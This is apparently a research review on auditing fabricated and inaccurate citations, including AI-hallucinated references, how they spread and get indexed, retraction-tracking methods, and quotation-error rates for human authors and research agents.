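Dates need particular care because anyone can backdate a document. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 records that claimed to be articles in them. The claimed publication years ran from 2020 to 2023, but the registration agency DataCite registered 99% of the DOIs in March and April 2026. An auditor who sorted such papers by their stated dates could easily mistake a late copy for the source, or wrongly conclude that a reference predates language models.

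The choice of model version matters just as much. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of the single-expert answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6% of those from Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later. An auditor who tested only the newer version would greatly underestimate how often people using the older one got that name. Developers eventually withdraw old versions, so this step will be impossible for some references.

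Suppose an auditor finds 60 papers, no two with an author in common, that cite some version of a non-existent article. There are 18 versions, and 33 of the papers use the most common one. The simple ratio of versions to papers is 18/60, or 30%, so the old method would class the other 42 references as copies.

The auditor then collects 2,000 answers from a suitable model. The title appears in 80 of them, and in 20 of those (25%) the details match the most common version exactly. If every author had got the reference separately from this model, about 15 of the 60 papers would contain that version, but 33 do.

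Let *T* be the number of papers, *n* the number with the most common version, and *q* that version's share of the model's references to the title. If *C* authors copied the most common version and the others each got a reference from the model, then *n* = *C* + *q*(*T* − *C*), and

$$C = \frac{n-qT}{1-q} = \frac{33-15}{0.75} = 24$$

By this estimate, 24 authors copied the reference and 36 did not, though nine of those 36 got the most common version from the model by chance. The estimate is quite uncertain, because a count of 20 out of 80 is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 36%. That puts the number of copies between 18 and 27, even before allowing for chance variation in the papers. If the model had given the most common version in 44 of the 80 references, 33 papers would be expected to contain it without any copying, which is the number the auditor found, so there would be no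 evidence of copying.

A surplus shows only that something besides separate invention made the version common. Authors may have copied it from a paper or from Google Scholar, or a chatbot may have found it on the web and passed it on. The auditor can test the last possibility by repeating the requests with web search switched on. Copying can also happen without a surplus, because if authors copy each version in proportion to how common it already is, the shares stay the same on average.

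If a model never produces the title in 2,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, about 30 of every 20,000 authors who asked would receive it. Since nobody outside the companies that run the models knows how many people ask about a given topic, the title's absence from the test answers cannot prove that authors copied the reference from another paper. Showing that would take other evidence, such as citations between the papers.

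### Non-existent works in Google Scholar

As non-existent references spread, they enter the indexes that auditors use to find them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations in other papers. The rise appears in all four of its collections.

In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues define a citation-only entry as a reference with no paper record that they can still find in Google Scholar, either as a citation record or as a title in another paper. Some of these entries are real works that no database holds, so the increase in entries is better evidence than their number. They also count a reference even if only one paper mentions it, so part of the increase may come from Google Scholar indexing the first paper to cite a work,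 even if no other paper has cited it.

To keep such entries from passing as real, their checker accepts a citation record only if it has at least three citations, or a title only if it appears in at least three records. This prevents a paper from confirming its own invented reference. But the checker would accept "Education governance and datafication", which has 43 citations, as a real work. It is therefore most likely to miss the invented references that have spread furthest.

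The rule also makes an audit's result depend on its date. If two papers cite a non-existent article in January and a third does so in June, a checker using this rule could flag both references in January and pass all three in July. A later audit of the same papers would find fewer fabrications, although nobody had corrected anything. Auditors should save the search results with the date, and compare rates from different years only if they ran the searches at about the same time.

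Zhao and colleagues tried other thresholds and found the same upward trend. But each alternative made the checker more lenient, either by lowering the citation requirement to two or by allowing looser title matches, so the tests do not show how many widely cited fabricated references a stricter rule would find.

A stricter rule would ignore evidence that comes only from other people's reference lists. A search result would count if it led to the text, the publisher's page for the article, a library's copy or the contents page of the journal issue. The rule would flag more real reports and old books, which someone would then have to look up. A library page is evidence that the work exists only if it records a copy that a library holds. Tay explains that some journal platforms turn each reference into a library link, and clicking on one can open what looks like a catalogue record, with an option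 to request the item.

The fake articles uploaded to Zenodo have working DOIs, so a program that only checks whether an identifier resolves would accept a reference to one. An auditor also has to check the journal named in the record, which in these cases does not exist. Brzozowski and Chung also found two papers in Semantic Scholar by "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models often give to fictional characters. Semantic Scholar apparently does not create entries from unmatched references, but that policy does not exclude these papers, because somebody has published the actual documents.

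Chatbots with web search may also mistake a citing page for proof that a work exists, as ChatGPT did when Tay asked it about the Williamson reference. This may partly explain why 13 models with search enabled averaged only 38% accuracy when Xu and colleagues asked them to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers. Guessing would have given 50%. But the models also misjudged most of the valid references, which contaminated search results cannot explain. Something else must have contributed, possibly the search setting or the way the experiment scored unclear answers.

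### Spread through model training

Researchers often warn that future models will learn non-existent references from today's papers and give them to new authors. Parts of this account have good support. Some open-access papers contain invented references, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* points out that developers often train models on collections of such papers. Models are also more likely to reproduce text that appears often in their training data, as *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) notes.

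It is still conjecture that models have picked up particular non-existent references in this way. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* presents the feedback loop as a fact, but the study it cites, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), found a different effect, in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Ansari's conference citation that had earlier appeared in a preprint fits the conjecture but does not prove it.

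Tay doubts that training matters much, because any one false reference makes up a tiny part of the training text. Niimi's experiment gives this view some support, because the model began to recall real papers at around 90 citations, about twice the number that the Williamson reference had in late 2025. But the wrong AugMix title, with 220 citations, is above that level. The comparison is rough, partly because people also mention real papers outside reference lists.

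Fewer repetitions might be enough, because a model can already produce "Education governance and datafication" from parts it knows well. A handful of papers containing the full reference might make that combination more likely. Nobody seems to have measured this.

Tay suggests checking whether models produce known non-existent references more often than expected. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could compare two models from the same family with web search off, one trained before the reference first appeared and one trained after. They would also need a set of equally plausible titles that no paper has ever cited, because a model's output can change between versions for unrelated reasons, as the fall in the frequency of the name Elena Vasquez shows. If only the cited title became more common in the later model, training would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need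 about 8,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the title's frequency from 0.1% to 0.3%.

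## Applying the methods of retraction tracking

Authors often keep citing a paper after a journal retracts it. Bibliometric researchers have developed methods for counting these citations, and software developers have built tools that warn authors about them. An auditor who finds the same non-existent reference in several papers has a similar problem. The counting methods work on such references with some changes, but most of the warning tools rely on a record of the cited work, and a non-existent work has no record of its own.

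### Measuring post-retraction citation

Retraction tracking requires a list of retracted papers, the papers that cite them, the dates of both, and the sentences containing the citations. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, started with 7,813 papers that PubMed had marked as retracted by August 2020. They found 169,434 citations of these papers in iCite, a US government database, and took the citing sentences from a collection of about two million open-access articles.

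They counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction. A manuscript can take months to reach publication, so an author whose paper appears soon after a retraction may have had no chance to learn of it. Other researchers have waited only one or six months, which counts more citations as post-retraction, including more from authors who could not have known.

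This left 13,252 citing passages. Software searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", and the passage itself for "error". It also flagged papers that cited the retraction notice. Hsiao and Schneider then read all 711 hits and discarded 100, including mentions of "neurite retraction" and "withdrawal symptoms". After adding other mentions of the same retracted papers in the same articles, they had 722 passages that acknowledged the retraction, or 5.4% of the total. The search would miss an author who called a paper "discredited" without using any of the search words, so the true share may be a little higher.

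Most earlier studies also found shares below 8%, but notorious papers are an exception. After the *Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, 71.7% of citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged a retraction. This suggests that many authors will mention a retraction if they know about it.

Hsiao and Schneider also summarise a case study by Schneider and colleagues of a fraudulent trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, retracted in 2008. Only five of 112 later citations mentioned the retraction. The researchers then took 35 of the later papers that described the trial's methods or results and looked at 161 papers citing those. They found 23 that relied on information from the trial without citing it directly, so a search for citations of the trial would have missed them.

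### Whether retraction reduces citation

Several recent studies report how often authors cite retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that 212 of 397 randomly chosen retracted papers (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that 90% of retracted papers had a post-retraction citation. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that 47.2% of citations came at least a year after retraction, but that is a share of citations, not of papers. These percentages don't show how many citations the papers would have received without the retractions.

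Estimating that requires a comparison group. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, matched 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with unretracted ones from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many a year later. If the ratio would otherwise have stayed at 1.3, retraction cut citations by about half in the first year and by nearly two-thirds in the second. The retracted papers still received about two citations each in the second year.

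The effect also depends on how well known a paper is. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) compared 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted papers that had the same number of citations up to the year of retraction. Highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction, perhaps because people who know a finding are more likely to pass on news of its retraction. In *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025), retracted articles with many news mentions gained citations after retraction. This seems to conflict with the first result, but some of those citations came from editorials, and a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand.

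Late notices may have little effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study by Studd and colleagues of 172 trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached other warnings to 79, on average five years after publication. Citations of papers with and without notices rose and fell similarly. With only 23 retractions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But many of the papers were already near their citation peak when the notices appeared.

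### Retraction data and alerts

The main list of retractions is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes. Mohasel Arjomandi's copy from October 2026 had 73,519 records and covered 62,735 retracted papers. Each record can include a DOI, the date of the notice and the reasons for it. Other sources often lack these retractions. Enago's *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them* cites a comparison of 49,924 publications marked as retracted in at least one of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 3% were marked in all four. Some of this disagreement must come from coverage, because an index cannot mark a paper it does not include.

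Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote can use this information to warn authors about retracted papers, but only if the retraction status is preserved in each transfer between databases. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article imported records for 47 retracted papers from Web of Science in bulk, and EndNote gave no alert. The records mentioned the retraction only in the article type field.

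NISO, a US standards organisation, has issued guidance on communicating retractions, meant to improve these transfers. Schneider had earlier run workshops on the same problem, and Illinois News Bureau reports that the proposals included public retraction notices, an agreed way to flag retracted papers and a standard set of metadata. There seems to be no direct evidence yet that the guidance has reduced citation of retracted papers.

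*Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports a randomized trial of email alerts. The researchers randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups and sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited those in one group. Over the following year, new citations did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions. The lack of a significant difference may be because the emails went to people who had already cited the articles, while many of the new citations came from others. DeVito and colleagues suggest that alerts in reference managers may already be having an effect, but they did not test this.

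Emails also rarely lead authors to correct their publications. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, covers 86 reviews and guidelines that had used retracted trials as evidence. The researchers emailed each publication's authors and, in some cases, also the editors. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of about half of these publications. A year after the emails, journals had corrected only nine.

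Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, uses a program called the Feet of Clay Detector to find papers that cite retracted work. He has posted public comments on more than 1,700 of these papers, asking readers to reassess them. Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether such citations predict later retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers and only the retractions known in January 2024. By October 2026, journals had retracted 0.27% of the papers with one reference to retracted work, compared with 0.035% of those with none.

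Some of that difference arises because retractions cluster in certain journals. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had roughly three times the odds of later retraction. But only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references were retracted, and 84% of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work. A reference to a retracted paper is therefore a reason to read the citing paper closely, but weak evidence that it will be retracted.

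Chatbots may also recommend retracted papers without a warning. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* examined 145 cases. In 115 of them, a collection of papers used to train language models contained a retracted paper but no mention of its retraction.

### What works for non-existent references

An auditor can track references to a non-existent work over time, but has to find the citing papers differently. Hsiao and Schneider could use a citation database because every retracted paper on their list had a PMID. A non-existent work has no such record, so the auditor must search the text of reference lists, many of which Crossref makes public. One commenter on Retraction Watch searched for references that named both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and reported finding over 300 suspicious articles. The auditor can then date each citing paper as in a retraction study.

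The starting date also has to change, because citing a non-existent work was never correct and so no retraction date separates acceptable citations from mistaken ones. An auditor could instead use the date someone publicly exposed the reference. For "Education governance and datafication", that would be the date of Williamson's blog post. The auditor could then see whether publicity slows the spread by comparing citations before and after exposure with those of similar references that nobody had exposed. The comparison should allow several months for manuscripts already on their way to publication.

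Coding the citing sentences is still useful, but the coder should now record whether the author treats the work as real. Papers about fabricated references cite them as examples, and counting those citations would exaggerate how far the references have spread. Searching for words such as "phantom", "hallucinated" and "non-existent" would help find these papers, though someone would still have to read the hits. The coder should also record what the reference supports, because removing a source for a background remark matters less than removing the only source for a method or result.

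Indirect spread needs checking too. According to the University of Eastern Finland, other articles have already cited some of the false references from one heavily affected paper, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Later authors could also repeat the claim and cite only the paper where they read it, as happened with the omega-3 trial.

However, a non-existent work does less damage than a retracted one to a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of several studies. *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials* discusses an analysis of 1,330 retracted trials that had entered 847 systematic reviews. Removing the trials changed the direction or statistical significance of the result in about 20.6% of cases. A non-existent trial has no data to include unless someone invents them too.

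Alerts are harder to adapt. A reference manager can recognise a retracted paper by its DOI, but a fabricated reference may have no DOI, one that leads nowhere, or one that belongs to a real paper. In the last case, an alert based on the DOI would warn everyone who correctly cited the real paper. Fabricated work also has no publisher responsible for it. The journal named in the reference can confirm that it never published the article, and the supposed author can deny having written it, but there is no article page on which to post a retraction notice.

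### A register of known non-existent references

Topaz and colleagues want research integrity databases to add a category for fabricated references. The easiest way to do this would be to label the papers that *contain* them, because those papers have DOIs and publishers. Warning authors about a particular reference would also require a register of the non-existent works themselves. An entry could look like this:

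| Field | Contents | Entry for the Williamson reference |
|---|---|---|
| Key | An entry number, plus title words and a supposed author to search for | "Education governance datafication", Williamson |
| Variants | Each version exactly as printed, including any identifier | 2021, *European Educational Research Journal*; 2022, *Education and Information Technologies*; others |
| Evidence | Who checked what, when, and with what result | Williamson's statement; the journals' contents pages, once checked |
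| Citing papers | DOI, date and citing sentence | The papers Spennemann collected, after removing any that discuss the reference as a fabrication |
| Status | Non-existent, unresolved, found to exist, or published later | Non-existent |

Jeremiah advises researchers who find a suspicious citation to save its title, journal, link, date and screenshots, along with a note of what looks wrong. Those records would be enough to open an entry, but not to mark the citation as "non-existent".

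The key has to cover many versions of the same fabricated reference. The details of the Williamson reference usually differ between the papers citing it, so requiring an exact match would miss many of them. Matching on title words and one author would catch more, but would also pick up real articles, because chimeric references often name people who work on the topic. An alert should therefore show the author the suspected match to check.

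Deciding when to list a reference is the hardest part. *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations* (2025) points out that it is usually trivial to prove that a reference is real, but slow and sometimes impossible to prove that it isn't. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues found that 69 of more than 3,200 papers had at least one reference they could not verify, and warn that incomplete details or unusual publications could explain some of these.

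Searching a few databases is not enough. Topaz and colleagues searched four, and about 9% of their flags were still wrong. A register that accepted all 4,046 flagged references would have wrongly listed about 360. These mistakes would probably most affect authors who publish outside the major English-language journals. The papers that Naddaf and Quill could not decide on included references to articles in regional non-English journals.

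A register therefore needs direct evidence. In a case reported by Retraction Watch, the hospital librarian Jessica Waite looked up the journal issues where two cited articles should have appeared and found different articles there. This shows the stated location is wrong, but a real article could still exist in another journal. Before listing the reference, someone should also search for the title elsewhere, including in its likely original language, and ask the supposed author or the journal. A reference to a report or thesis often gives no volume or pages to check, so it should stay "unresolved" unless the named author or institution denies that the work exists.

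A mistaken listing could do lasting harm by discouraging people from citing a real work. The register should remove an entry as soon as anyone supplies a copy of the work with good evidence that it predates the reference. Someone could also write a paper under a listed title later, or upload a fake one, so the register needs a "published later" status and a date.

The number of possible entries is another problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone, more than twice the number of retracted papers in the entire Retraction Watch database. If each were a separate work and took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 37,000 hours, or a full year for roughly 20 people.

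Most of those entries would never be useful, because few non-existent references recur. The ten titles that recur in Xu and colleagues' audit account for only 48 of its 739 invalid references. A register that listed each title after its first appearance could have caught the 38 later appearances, or 5% of the total. Fifteen of those 38 use an incorrect title for AugMix, which is a real paper, so that title would not belong in the register. A collection larger than the audit's eight conferences would contain more repeats, but searching for the cited work would still catch most invented references without a register.

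The register would be most useful for fabricated references that are cited often enough to pass such a search. The Williamson reference, for example, has enough citations in Google Scholar to pass Zhao and colleagues' check. A carefully checked register limited to widely cited fabrications could correct such mistakes and would be short enough for people to maintain.

### Correcting and retracting the citing papers

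Nobody can retract a work that does not exist, so any formal correction has to apply to the papers that cite it. According to the University of Eastern Finland, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers in the audit by Topaz and colleagues. Many of those papers were less than a year old when the team checked in February 2026, and publishers may not have known about the references. Retractions can also be slow. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found median delays ranging from weeks to years, depending on the publisher.

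A journal needs less proof to act on a citing paper than a register needs to list a reference, because the journal can ask the authors to produce the source. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its two editors and its deputy editor. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details to verify the references, found that their answers did not resolve the concerns, and retracted the editorial on November 12.

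In another case, Cabanac received an alert about a citation in the *International Dental Journal* and did not recognise the cited work. Its title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and had a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the reference in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and in March the journal issued a correction replacing it with the real preprint. Brett Duane, one of the authors, told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, that the authors had added it by accident while drafting, and that it did not affect their conclusions.

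Editors and researchers disagree about whether journals should normally retract or correct papers with fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of major medical journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They say that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully. Topaz and the bioethicist David Resnik think the decision should depend on what the reference supports. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough if a paper has only one or two fabricated references and its main findings do not depend on them.

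The choice affects most of the papers in the audit, since 2,564 of the 2,810 had only one or two fabrications. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require retracting all of them, while Topaz's would allow corrections wherever the references were incidental. Topaz's rule takes more work to apply, because an editor has to read each citing sentence and judge how much depends on it. An auditor following the reference's spread would do the same coding, so the audit could supply much of the evidence.

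Some references need stricter treatment under this approach. Resnik and the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini argue that references can serve as data in literature reviews and bibliometric studies. They consider it data fabrication, and therefore misconduct, when non-existent references directly support the conclusions of such a study. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, says that PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which institutions have to judge. A journal can still correct or retract the paper even if nobody can establish intent.

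Publishers also consider how the error arose. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented the cause, such as a translation tool, and shown that their papers were otherwise reliable. Springer Nature corrects papers in such cases, but Graf says the references more often reflect broader problems with the content. Cabanac wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly, before they decide between correction and retraction. This would warn readers during an investigation that might last months.

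The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, updated its advice on retraction in 2025. According to ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, the new guidelines support retraction if something compromised the publication process, such as a paper mill or citation manipulation. An author who carelessly accepts a chatbot's reference has not necessarily manipulated citations, so the citation manipulation example does not clearly cover the most common cases. The guidelines also set no deadline for a decision. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, a member of COPE says the time needed varies too widely to set one.

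Whatever the journal decides, its notice should print the false reference in full and state that the work does not exist. If the notice gives only the replacement, someone who later finds the old reference in a saved copy or another paper can't connect it with the correction. However, a chatbot with web search might treat the printed title as evidence that the work exists. Labelling the title "non-existent reference" in both the notice and its metadata would make that mistake less likely.

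## Checking whether a real source supports the claim

An author can cite a real, unretracted paper with every bibliographic detail correct and still misreport what the paper found. Medical researchers have checked for these quotation errors systematically since 1985 by reading each source and comparing it with the claim. Their method works just as well on text from a language model.

### Grading a citation

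In this field a "quotation" is any passage that cites a source, even if it does not repeat the source's words. A careful study has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of quotations.
2. Write down the claim that each source has to support, leaving out any part of the sentence that rests on a different source.
3. Read the source and find the passages that bear on the claim.
4. Grade the match.
5. Have a second coder grade the same quotations independently, and measure how often the two agree.

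Most studies have instead sampled entries from reference lists, so when an article cites one source for several claims, they have to choose which result to record. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull looked at ten studies that reported errors per reference. Four recorded the most serious error, one the least serious, and one the result for the first mention. The other four did not explain their choice.

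The grades have changed little since the 1980s. Most of the examples in the table come from Mogull's review.

| Grade | Relation between source and claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The source contradicts the claim | Authors cited a study as evidence that their subjects' blood lead was too low to harm the kidneys. In that study, rats still had kidney damage after their blood lead returned to normal. |
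| Major | The source does not deal with the claim | Authors cited a paper on treating oesophageal cancer as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of it. |
| Minor | The claim is broader than the finding, without changing it much | Authors wrote that blood retinol had no link with cancer. The source covered only breast cancer. |
| Minor | A detail is wrong | Authors wrote "42 patients". The source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. |
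| Indirect | The source only cites the evidence | Authors cited a review article for the result of a trial. |

Coders also have to decide how literally to read a claim. If an author writes that psychiatrists have long debated a question, a strict coder would want a source about the debate. Jergas and Baethge accepted sources that were merely examples of the debate, and believe most other researchers did the same.

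Two coders will often agree by luck, because most quotations are correct. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two coders each mark 17% of quotations as wrong, they will agree on 72% by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.65. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it, which is good by the usual standards. Minor errors are much harder to agree on. Only one study in Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review calculated kappa for them separately, and it was 0.26. An auditor should therefore report major errors separately, because a total that includes minor errors depends more on who did the coding.

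### Why the estimates range from 14.5% to 25%

In 2015, Jergas and Baethge combined 28 studies of medical journals and estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error, including 11.9% with a major one. In their 2025 update, Baethge and Jergas added 18 studies, bringing the total to 32,074 quotations and references, and the estimate fell to 16.9%, including 8.0% with a major error.

The estimate fell because the denominator changed, not because authors had become more careful. The earlier estimate mostly used the number of references, and the later one used the number of quotations. If a study had not reported how many quotations it covered, Baethge and Jergas multiplied its number of references by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference. Applying this rule to the original 28 studies gives 17.0%, almost the same as the new estimate.

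They also found no trend in studies of quotations published between 1984 and 2022. The confidence interval allows for a fall from 16.9% to about 13% over ten years, or a rise to about 20%, so they could have missed a modest change. Nearly all of these studies predate ChatGPT, so 16.9% is a reasonable baseline for human authors.

Baethge and Jergas's estimate of the quotation error rate may be a little low. Suppose a study checked one quotation for each of 100 references and found 25 errors. The rate per quotation is 25%, but assuming that the study covered 156 quotations lowers it to 16%. The 22 studies that needed this adjustment averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Baethge and Jergas also regard their method as conservative.

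Mogull's 2017 estimate of 14.5% uses a similar adjustment, with 1.66 quotations per reference. It covers mainly original research articles and excludes indirect references where the data allowed. Seven of the 15 studies reported indirect references separately, and these made up a further 10.4% of quotations. About two-thirds of the errors in the 14.5% were major, which is roughly 9% of all quotations. The 2025 update found 8.0%, so the reviews agree more closely on major errors than on total errors.

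Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from *Science*, *Nature* and three other leading journals and found a total error rate of 25%. According to Times Higher Education, 12.9% of the citations were "impossible to substantiate". For example, some authors wrote that they had used the same methods as an earlier paper, which can't be checked by reading that paper. Another 8.5% of citations were unsubstantiated and 3.6% were partly so. Smith and Cumberledge wrote that their total fits well with rates in other fields, but its resemblance to the 25.4% from 2015 is largely a coincidence, because without the impossible category the rate is 12.1%, which is lower than in medicine.

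| Source | Denominator | What affects the comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | Mostly references | Includes some indirect references | 25.4% |
| The same 28 studies, recalculated | Quotations, partly estimated | Includes some indirect references | 17.0% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | Quotations, partly estimated | Includes some indirect references | 16.9% |
| Mogull | Quotations, partly estimated | Excludes most indirect references | 14.5% |
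| Smith and Cumberledge | Citations | Includes claims that no source could confirm | 25% |
| The same, without those claims | Citations | Small sample | 12.1% |

People who know the cited work well do not necessarily find more errors. Cited authors surveyed by Wakeling and colleagues reported errors at almost the same rate as the 2025 update found. Pavlovic and colleagues, whose study the survey report also describes, checked 7,438 citations of 27 heavily cited papers by members of their own team. The papers' first authors helped judge the doubtful cases, and the error rate was 9.2%.

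Part of the variation in error rates reflects real differences between journals. Mogull compared two studies of orthopaedic journals that found rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. The studies had two journals in common and found similar rates for them, about 23% and 20% for one and 16% in both studies for the other. The choice of the remaining journals therefore probably explains most of the gap. Baethge and Jergas calculate from the spread of past results that a new study in medicine could find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%, so an auditor should not consider a rate of 30% in one journal extraordinary.

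### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

Authors misquote a few sources much more often than average error rates suggest. Wakeling and colleagues list studies that each checked citations to a single publication, with error rates from 7.8% to 98%. The highest rate is for a commentary that argued against using a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. Systematic reviews cited the commentary as support for the scale.

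The best-known case is a five-sentence letter that Porter and Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reproduces part of it. Porter and Jick had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one opioid. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. The hospital stays were brief, so the files could not show what happens to people who take opioids at home for months or years.

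In 2017, Leung and colleagues counted the letter's citations and published the results in the same journal. Inverse reports that they found 608 citations, 439 of which (72%) used the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe. Citations rose sharply after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Most of the citing authors did not mention that the patients had been in hospital, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. The journal then added an editor's note to the letter.

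The 439 citations are not all quotation errors. They could include accurate reports of the letter, such as a statement that addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids. Omitting the hospital setting is better evidence of misuse, because readers would then assume the finding applied to long-term treatment.

Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. That is plausible, but a citation count measures how far a claim spread through journals, not how many doctors changed their prescriptions because of it. The launch of a new drug also gave authors a reason to look for reassuring evidence, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

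The mistake is easy to repeat. Inverse's article about the misuse of the letter summarises the letter as a finding about patients with chronic pain, whom it does not mention.

### Grading one claim

CBS News quotes a paper that cited the letter for the claim that a "pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction". A coder can check each part of this claim against the letter.

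| Part of the claim | Evidence in the letter | Match |
|---|---|---|
| People with pain | Hospital patients who received at least one opioid | Not clearly the same group |
| No history of abuse | No history of addiction | Close |
| No risk of addiction | Four documented cases | Contradicted |

The error is major because the letter contradicts the claim's central point. If the claim were instead "Addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids", it would be accurate. The version "Four of 39,946 patients given opioids became addicted" would have a minor error, because only 11,882 of the patients received the drugs.

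The claim "Addiction is rare in patients who take opioids for pain" is harder to grade. One coder might call it a minor generalisation. Another might call it a major error because the letter has no evidence on long-term use, and that would be the better grade if the claim appeared in a paper about chronic pain. Coders should record their reason along with the grade so they can see whether they disagree about the source or about how the author used it.

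### Do the sources in model answers support them?

A deep research agent is a program in which a language model runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audits such reports with two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. If a statement cites source 2 but only sources 1 and 4 support it, the statement may be true but the citation is wrong. An auditor who checked only the report's accuracy would miss the wrong citation.

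In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. Their software extracted each citation and opened its link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
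| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Developers have since released newer models, but the gap between the last two columns matters for any audit, because a reader who finds that a link leads to a page on the right topic still knows little about whether the claim is right.

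As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately.

Their scoring may also have contributed. If a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to every preceding sentence that had no citation. If a four-sentence passage ended with a citation whose source supported only the last sentence, they would record one success and three failures. A human coder who took the citation to cover only the last sentence would record one correct quotation. If longer searches led the models to write more uncited sentences between citations, the score would have fallen even with no change in how well the models matched sources to claims.

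For the same reason, these results are not comparable with the 16.9% for human authors. The judge model also counted uncertain cases as failures, and Onweller and colleagues checked only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

Support rates were much higher on another test, DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that also supplied some of the questions for Onweller and colleagues. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a different set of tasks, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Both the systems and the scoring rules differed between these tests, and the published rates do not separate the two effects.

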